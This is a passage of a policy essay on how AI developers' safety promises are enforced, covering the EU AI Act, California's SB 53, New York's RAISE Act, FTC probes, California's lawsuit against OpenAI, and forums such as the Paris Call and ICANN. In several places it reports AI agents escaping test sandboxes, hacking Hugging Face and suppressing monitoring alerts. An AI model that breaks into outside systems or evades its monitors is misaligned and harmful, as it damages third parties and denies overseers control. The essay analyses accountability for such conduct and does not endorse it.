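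Both companies' agents had broken into outside systems during testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

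On that reading, the Act would treat two developers with equally insecure sandboxes differently depending on whether an agent escaped. The Code could partly fill this gap, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to manage risks during development too. But if the Act doesn't cover testing, the Commission probably couldn't fine a company for breaking that part of the Code.

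### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish them and comply with them. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also cover safeguards, protection of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and risks from models the company uses internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds for judging a model's risk or specify which safeguards are good enough. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the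 change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour, so publicity and legal discovery would probably worry it more than the fine.

An early dispute showed that enforcement depends heavily on how a company words its framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High for hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 means that a court could settle what would previously have been an argument about the company's good faith,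 but the court would have to interpret a text that OpenAI wrote and can change.

SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that claimed to monitor all its tests when it didn't.

The law's rules on reporting incidents have a gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. The attack might still have qualified under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around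 its controls. OpenAI could have disputed that, though, because the clause requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe and excludes tests designed to bring out such deception.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

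The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company had promised, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. Without the ban, a developer with an undemanding framework can follow both states' laws and still release a dangerous model.

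### The Federal Trade Commission

Older consumer law can also apply to promises that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

American privacy promises acquired some legal force through FTC deception cases. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking promises about its users' privacy. Facebook settled without a fine but agreed to an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated that order. A first deception case usually ends in an order, and the large fines come if the company breaks it, so an AI developer is unlikely to be punished quickly for breaking a promise.

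A senior official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

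The FTC had been retreating from some AI cases. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly on the grounds that the order burdened innovation. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the FTC now does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) calls the agency's recent theory of deception by AI companies "fairly aggressive". So a false safety promise may now be one of the better grounds for a federal case.

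The FTC could also base a case on what signatories say about the White House Accord. If a company announced on 31 December that it had hired an external auditor when it hadn't, that would be a false statement of fact. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company's board committee failed to meet in January, because the company had only said it would aim to have the committee meet.

The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. People who use a chatbot to plan meals may not care whether its developer monitors hacking tests, but a business that gives an AI agent access to its computers probably does.

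### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including unauthorised access to other people's systems and misleading statements about safety. The other alleges a public nuisance, meaning harm or danger to a community or a considerable number of people.

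California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

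OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the state. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports him saying that the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

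Other developers could reduce their exposure to the deception claim by saying less about their testing. That would not protect them from the nuisance claim, which depends on what a company did and the danger it created. But nuisance law is an imprecise way to regulate AI, because a judge would have to weigh the danger of certain tests against their value with few accepted standards to go by.

The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, the penalty would be only $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading communications to doctors and patients separately, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

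An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, said a judge could require better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. An early settlement could keep much of that evidence private.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI under the same unfair competition law on 29 September, relying on California's ban on unauthorised computer access. It asked the court to order OpenAI to stop its technology from entering other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), the group acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action.

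Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, and the group says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. Bonta doesn't have to show such a loss. This is a strong argument for having a public enforcer, because a company that suffers an attack may prefer to stay on good terms with the developer than to sue.

California also has an agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that Bonta cleared the company's 2025 restructuring after signing a binding agreement with security commitments, including one to have an internal committee review each model's safety. Because OpenAI wanted the state's approval, Bonta had leverage that the White House lacked when it collected promises in 2023. Few developers will need a state's approval to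 restructure, though.

### The Bangladesh Accord

A company can also give private organisations the right to enforce its promises. The best-known example came from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands. The brands didn't own the factories inside, and their voluntary codes of conduct had not kept the workers safe.

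Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories. It worked like this:

1. Independent engineers inspected each factory, and the Accord published their reports with a schedule of repairs.
2. Brands had to require their suppliers to make the repairs, help ensure that they could afford them, and stop buying from those that refused.
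3. A committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, handled disputes.
4. If either side rejected the committee's decision, it could go to binding arbitration. Courts in a brand's home country could then enforce the award.

In 2016 the unions used the last step and took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, claiming that the brands had not done enough to get factories repaired. Both cases ended in settlements, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The cases lasted more than a year and the brands' names stayed secret, but the unions had shown that the contract could cost a signatory money.

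Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies declined to join the Bangladesh Accord and instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance paid for inspections, published results and dropped factories that failed to improve. But no union signed its agreement, so workers' representatives could not take a member company to arbitration.

| | Accord | Alliance |
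|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200, many of them European | About 30, mostly North American |
| Unions | Signed the contract and shared control | Did not sign |
| Inspection results | Published | Published |
| Could unions force a brand into arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Repairs reported complete | About 84% in spring 2018 | 93% in December 2018 |

The Alliance, the weaker agreement, reported the higher figure, 93%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The Alliance had several more months, and its figure covered only the factories still in its programme after it had suspended 178 others. Hundreds of factories also supplied brands in both schemes, so pressure from the Accord could raise the Alliance's figure.

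In 2016 labour groups used the Accord's inspection records to examine 175 factories that both schemes covered and that the Alliance rated as on track. They found that 62% still lacked adequate fire exits and 47% had major structural problems. The groups were not neutral, since they had helped set up the Accord, but the records they used were published and anyone could check them.

We can't tell from the comparison how many repairs binding arbitration caused, because brands chose which scheme to join and the two groups differed in size, suppliers and home country. At most, it suggests that published inspections and the threat of losing customers can get a lot of repairs done even when unions have no right to sue. The $2.3 million settlement is stronger evidence for arbitration, because the Alliance gave unions no way to pursue such a claim.

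OpenAI, for example, could sign a contract with some of its largest customers and an employees' association, promising to monitor every hacking test. If it failed to, any of them could take the company to an arbitrator, who could order it to run the monitors and pay for an outside review. The contract would need to require OpenAI to share its monitoring records, since the other parties could not otherwise discover a violation.

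It would be hard to get an AI developer to sign such an agreement. The garment brands faced public anger, unions with a ready draft and competitors that were signing too. They promised mainly to put pressure on their suppliers, whereas an AI developer would be accepting limits on its own laboratories. Large customers have some bargaining power, but they may use it to protect their own data rather than other people's computers. Arbitration would be far too slow to stop an attack carried out over a weekend, though it might get a company to fix its monitors before the next attack.

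### Promising less

If only companies that make promises can be penalized for breaking them, companies have a reason to promise less. Suppose a public promise to monitor every test would earn a developer $5 million a year in extra business, and the developer expects a 10% chance of breaking it each year. A $20 million penalty would cost the developer an average of $2 million a year, so the promise would still be worth making. A $100 million penalty would cost it an average of $10 million a year, so it would do better to say that it "aims to monitor tests where appropriate".

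The larger penalty might also make the company more careful. If better software cut the chance of failure to 2%, the expected cost would fall to $2 million, and the promise would be worthwhile again as long as the software cost less than $3 million a year. Liability can therefore lead a company either to make a vaguer promise or to keep its promise more reliably, depending largely on how much compliance costs.

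AI companies show signs of caution about what they commit to. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets it try ambitious rules without risking a fine whenever one proves unworkable, but its best-known promises may not be the ones California can most easily enforce. Two months later Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Liability can't explain all the caution, because Anthropic blamed competition rather than legal risk, and many companies' frameworks were vague before any law made them enforceable.

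Punishing companies for what they reveal could also make them less open. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including its disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A prosecutor can hardly be expected to ignore such evidence, but other companies' lawyers may now advise against publishing anything similar. American aviation partly addresses this problem. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI law could likewise reduce fines for companies that report incidents quickly, without protecting them from claims by people they have harmed.

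The surest remedy is to ensure that companies gain nothing by declining to make promises. The EU does this better than California, because a developer that rejects the EU's Code of Practice still has to evaluate its models and reduce their risks. California's SB 53 requires every large developer to have a framework but lets it choose undemanding thresholds. A state could set minimum thresholds and let companies promise more, with smaller penalties for breaking the additional promises.

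### After the November 2026 elections

Federal law looked unlikely while Republicans controlled Congress and the Trump administration favoured self-policing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November elections. From January, Democrats will control committees that can issue subpoenas, which Trump cannot veto. Developers may therefore have to answer questions from Congress before it passes any law.

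Legislation will be harder. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need some Republican support. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto.

A new AI safety caucus in the House has both Republican and Democratic leaders, but cooperation on the FRONTIER Act already looks strained. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless lawmakers pass it first, so its supporters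 will probably have to reintroduce it.

The elections probably did more to protect the state laws. The administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill. A Democratic Congress is less likely to override SB 53 or the RAISE Act with a weaker federal law, and Trahan's new draft would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the draft itself.

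Democrats also won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general of both parties were already active. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Attorneys general can bring cases under existing consumer law without waiting for Congress, though a developer could then face different court orders in different states.

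## What happens when states, companies and civil society sit at one table?

California can sue a developer and the EU can fine one, but neither can write rules for every government and company. A multi-stakeholder forum can at least bring many of them together, along with some of their critics. How much influence each participant has depends on its role:

- **Consultation.** It can give an opinion, which the people in charge are free to ignore.
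- **Drafting.** It writes the text that others accept or reject, so it largely decides which options they consider.
- **Voting.** Its choice counts toward the decision, but others can outvote it.
- **Veto.** It can block a decision alone.

A forum where every member has a veto tends to adopt weak rules. Suppose five developers are negotiating a deadline for reporting serious incidents, and the shortest deadlines they would accept are 2, 3, 5, 15 and 30 days. If all five must agree, the strictest possible deadline is 30 days. A majority could set it at 5 days, but the other two might then leave. Voluntary forums often face this problem because a company that dislikes the result can decline to sign.

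### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included heads of government, executives from seven companies, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and representatives of civil society. The meeting produced a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

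| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

LawZero is Bengio's AI safety non-profit, and Ifri is a French institute for international relations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list of states but leaves out Sakana AI and all four civil society groups. The three extra states may have signed overnight, since the Call was open to new endorsements, or the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories. That evening, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) still put the number of states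 at six.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list. Of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI joined the Paris Call. Microsoft, which had stayed out of the Accord, also joined the Call.

Macron nonetheless claimed to have "secured commitments from everyone", in a post translated by NDTV (*Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). He had attracted a different group at a larger Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the declaration but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). France did not sign a September 2026 call by leaders of more than 20 countries for stronger human oversight of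 advanced AI (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*), although the Paris Call appears to cite it approvingly.

### What the signatories promised

Governments, researchers and developers agreed to create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will concentrate on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could let researchers compare results from different developers without first working out how each had run its tests. But the signatories did not define "sensitive" or decide who would apply the label, so a developer might be able to keep an embarrassing result out of the repository by calling it a security risk.

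The section on responsibility contains the firmest wording. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. Companies often have to comply anyway where such standards exist, as in the EU, and elsewhere the commitment requires little until a government writes standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

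Developers made a weaker promise about outside testing of their own models. They will disclose the models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI's existing arrangements let it redact what its embedded evaluators publish, and this wording would not require it to change them.

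The developers also promised to have ways to shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. That makes the promise relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since the agents responsible were taking an internal test. But OpenAI's main difficulty in July was noticing what its agents were doing, and the Call doesn't specify what should trigger a shutdown or who can order one.

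A developer also can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, because anyone can download the weights. The signatories only acknowledged the risk of abliteration, which alters such a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They would find it hard to promise much more without giving up open weights, which some of them publish.

Governments, researchers and developers committed to sharing information about incidents, but the details are tentative. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents consistently and warning one another promptly, and they will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for warnings, although OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches under the EU's Code of Practice. The Call does cover early signs of serious harm as well as the harm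 itself. In May, for example, an OpenAI team noticed agents misusing a shared internal service, two months before the attack.

Governments promised confidential channels through which company employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This may be one of the more practical measures, because employees often see a problem long before outsiders do. ABC Color also reports a commitment to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, but in the published text governments only "recognize the need" for laws that do so.

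### CeSIA's objection

According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, objected that the Call lacks enforcement power. The signatories did not agree on shared risk limits, so if two companies got the same alarming test result, one could release its model while the other held its model back. Libnanews notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

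CeSIA had made a similar argument about EU law in *Attachez vos ceintures*, which points out that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs third-party certification before anyone can sell it in Europe, while AI developers assess themselves against their own levels of acceptable risk. The comparison is a little unfair to regulators, since a pressure cooker can fail in far fewer ways and engineers have had much longer to study them. But it shows that letting the manufacturer choose the safety limit is unusual.

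No signatory is known to have answered CeSIA directly. Supporters could reply that fewer would have signed a text with common limits, and that governments need comparable test results before setting sensible limits. Macron presented his efforts as a first step. In an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he said France would push for European rules and urge the Americans, Canadians and others to adopt similar ones.

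That is a reasonable defence if the next step has a date, but the Call gives none. The signatories also built on the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies had at least promised to set their own limits and to stop if they couldn't stay within them. Mistral signed both texts, but two years after Seoul it had still not published a framework.

Civil society's role in the Call is unclear. Four groups endorsed it, but the published text does not identify its drafters or contain the words "civil society". Researchers share two of the three main commitments, and whistleblowers get a reporting channel. Advocacy groups, unions and people harmed by AI have no part in carrying out the rest.

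### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU gave outsiders a more clearly defined role when it prepared its Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The process had four main stages:

1. In the summer of 2024 the European Commission's AI Office invited companies, academics, civil society groups and others to apply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September.
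2. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the drafts. They published three between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each.
3. The experts published the final version in July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the member states then judged whether it was adequate.
4. Each developer decided whether to sign.

Most participants, including most companies, were consulted. The experts drafted the Code, and public authorities could reject it. Developers could not veto it, but they could refuse to sign.

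In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected that large developers could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups were mostly limited to written comments and crowded online meetings, where participants voted on which questions the chairs should answer.

The workshops made practical sense because the chairs needed to know whether a proposed test was feasible, and companies were unlikely to discuss their security in front of hundreds of people. But in a private meeting, a company can claim that a rule is unworkable with no one there to contradict it. The chairs could have published minutes with the secrets removed, or invited a few independent specialists bound by confidentiality.

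It is hard to tell how much the extra access changed the Code. In the third draft, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of optional ones. Civil society groups protested, though other European laws arguably already deal with discrimination. Companies didn't get everything they wanted either, since the final version still included outside evaluation and Meta refused to sign it.

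Small organisations could sometimes get their wording adopted. Segerie (2026), CeSIA's executive director, claims in his CV that the final draft included some of his recommendations verbatim. A CV is not independent evidence, but the claim is plausible because chairs on a tight deadline have good reason to use clear wording that someone else has already written. This favours groups whose technical staff can turn a concern into a workable rule within a couple of weeks.

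### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Every UN member state can take part in the two forums that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and write an annual summary for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

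Scientists could apply for the panel through an open call. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest. These rules make it hard for one country or company to dominate the panel, though they do not exclude scientists who work for developers.

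Panel members draft their own report, but the UN General Assembly asked for findings that are relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs. Companies and civil society groups can speak there but have no vote on UN decisions. The Paris Call's signatories made more specific promises, but they were a small and mostly wealthy group. Countries that will use frontier models without building any have a better chance of being heard at the UN.

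The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives some reason to take such a panel seriously. It has no power over emissions, yet governments have relied on its reports for decades when negotiating treaties. The AI panel has a harder job, because a report that takes a year to write may describe models that developers have already replaced. Developers also hold much of the evidence, and the Assembly gave the panel no right to demand it.

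### The Partnership on AI

Companies and civil society govern the Partnership on AI together, without states. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. It now has more than 100 partners, including universities, media organisations and advocacy groups. Its founders set up a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors.

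Those directors can vote on how the Partnership spends its money and what it works on. Its staff and partners have produced guidance on subjects such as labelling AI-generated media and releasing foundation models safely. But the board has no vote on what Microsoft or Google does with its own models, so an equal share of power in the forum gives civil society very little power over the companies.

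The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted to ban some uses of facial recognition. A consensus-seeking body with many technology companies as members was unlikely to support such a ban. The Partnership's remaining civil society members kept working on the guidance.

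### Walking out of the Kimberley Process

The diamond trade shows what a civil society group gains and loses by leaving a more powerful forum. In the 1990s, rebels in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. The campaign groups Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada documented the trade, and their reports helped push governments and diamond companies into the negotiations that created the Kimberley Process, which began operating in 2003.

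Countries in the Kimberley Process certify that their exports of rough diamonds are free of conflict diamonds, and trade only with one another. The threat of exclusion is serious. In 2004 the Process expelled the Republic of Congo, which could not explain where its exports came from, and readmitted it only three years later. Governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Companies and civil society groups are observers, who can join working groups and inspection visits but cannot vote.

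The main dispute in the Kimberley Process was over its narrow definition of "conflict diamonds". The term covers diamonds that rebels sell to fight legitimate governments, but not diamonds linked to abuses by a government's own forces. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields and, according to human rights groups, killed about 200 miners. The Process restricted exports from Marange, but agreed in November 2011 to let certain mines there resume exports. Global Witness left the Process the following month, and IMPACT, formerly Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017.

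When Global Witness left, it stopped lending its name to certificates that it thought misled shoppers. Its departure also drew attention to Marange and let it campaign for stricter laws without defending a scheme it no longer believed in. But it gave up its place in the working groups and on inspection visits, which had regularly given it information about how governments applied the rules.

Its departure did not change the definition, and governments had still not agreed on a broader one at the end of 2025. Other groups, many of them African, stayed in the civil society coalition with good reason, since an organisation near a mine may need contact with its own government more than a campaign group in London does.

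Leaving would have had more effect if the Process had needed the groups' consent to continue. Global Witness had no vote, so it could only hope that its absence would embarrass those who did. Similarly, if LawZero or SaferAI withdrew its support for the Paris Call, journalists would probably notice, but every company's obligations would stay the same. CeSIA kept its freedom to criticise by not signing.

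### How ICANN got real power

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) can make decisions that cost companies money. This Californian non-profit coordinates the internet's naming system, including which endings, such as .com or .org, a web address can have. The companies that run these endings, called registries, sign contracts with ICANN. A registry that lost its place in the central directory would become unreachable for almost everyone, so it can't ignore ICANN the way an AI developer can ignore a declaration.

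ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee drawn from different parts of the internet community chooses eight. Three organisations concerned with internet addresses and domain names choose two each, a body representing ordinary users chooses one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Businesses and non-commercial groups help write domain name policies before the board votes on them.

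Governments mainly advise ICANN. If they agree on advice, the board must look for a compromise before rejecting it, and rejection requires at least 60% of the board's votes, or 10 directors if all 16 take part. Until 2016 the US government also supervised ICANN's most important technical work through a contract. When the contract ended, a group of bodies representing governments, businesses, technical organisations and users gained the power to reject ICANN's budget, remove directors and dismiss the whole board.

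The dispute over .org shows the difference between consultation and a veto. In 2019 ICANN removed the limits on what the .org registry could charge, even though nearly all of the thousands of people who wrote in objected. Later that year the registry's non-profit owner agreed to sell it to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. Charities and digital rights groups feared higher prices and censorship. This time ICANN had a contractual right to withhold consent, and its board used it to block the sale in April 2020.

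The charities had the support of California's attorney general, whose office supervises Californian non-profits. He wrote to ICANN two weeks before the decision, urging it to reject the sale. We can't tell how the board would have voted without his letter. But civil society groups had a much better chance of winning because they were opposing a specific sale that ICANN could block.

ICANN also depends financially on the industry it oversees, because most of its income comes from fees on domain names. Giving users a share in choosing the board reduces the risk this dependence creates but doesn't remove it.

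ICANN would be hard for an AI forum to copy because developers can train and sell models without being listed in any shared directory. But they need advanced chips and large data centres. If governments made access to these conditional on following a forum's rules, the forum could have power like ICANN's. The largest chip and cloud companies would then have a strong interest in who sat on its board.

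### Who decides in each forum

| Forum | States | Companies | Civil society | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Sign or refuse | Sign or refuse | Endorse; role in drafting unclear | Voluntary promises |
| EU Code | Accept or reject the final text | Comment, attend separate workshops, then sign or refuse | Comment | A route to complying with the AI Act |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Vote on the panel's members | Speak at the Dialogue | Speak at the Dialogue | Scientific findings and discussion |
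| Partnership on AI | No formal share | Vote on the board | Vote on the board | The Partnership's own projects and guidance |
| Kimberley Process | Each has a veto | Observe and advise | Observe and advise | Who can trade rough diamonds |
| ICANN | Advise, with extra weight when united | Help write policy and choose directors | Help write policy and choose directors | Domain name rules and contracts |

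A vote is worth little if the forum decides nothing important, as the Partnership shows. A veto over an important decision can protect bad practice as easily as it protects the public, since any government in the Kimberley Process can use one to keep the definition narrow. None of the AI forums gives civil society a vote on whether a company can release a dangerous model. (Some global health partnerships do give it votes on how to spend billions of dollars.)

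### Influence outside the meeting

Formal roles leave out much of how companies influence policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which examines capture in the United States. Experts described several ways in which industry can gain influence:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
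| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, jobs or access |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials and the public learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Gaining deference because of prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

The experts worried most that the United States would end up with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals too far ahead of others. Seventeen interviews can identify possible channels through which companies influence policy, but they can't show how often companies succeed. The figures are counts of how many experts raised each channel, so agenda-setting may just be easier to notice than media capture.

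Agenda-setting is the channel of influence most relevant to forums like the one in Paris, because a company doesn't have to oppose a proposal that nobody makes. The Paris Call covers hacking, weapons and loss of control, as developers' own safety frameworks already do, and sets no limit on how fast companies can develop new models. This is consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove it, because independent scientists such as Bengio have long prioritized those dangers too, and governments have their own reasons to avoid slowing down a valuable industry.

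Companies also spend heavily on politics. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government, on AI and many other subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Election spending is now much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had reportedly put $65 million into political groups of its own.

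Anthropic backed the other side that month, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. So AI companies do not all want the same laws, and one company's money can sometimes offset another's. But a member of Congress who hears from two well-funded campaigns, each backed by a developer's money, may still hear little from people with no stake in the industry.

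Much of the money for AI safety non-profits also comes from people who made their fortunes in technology. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors that included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by a former Google chief executive. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also donated. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so non-profits could become more dependent on such donors.

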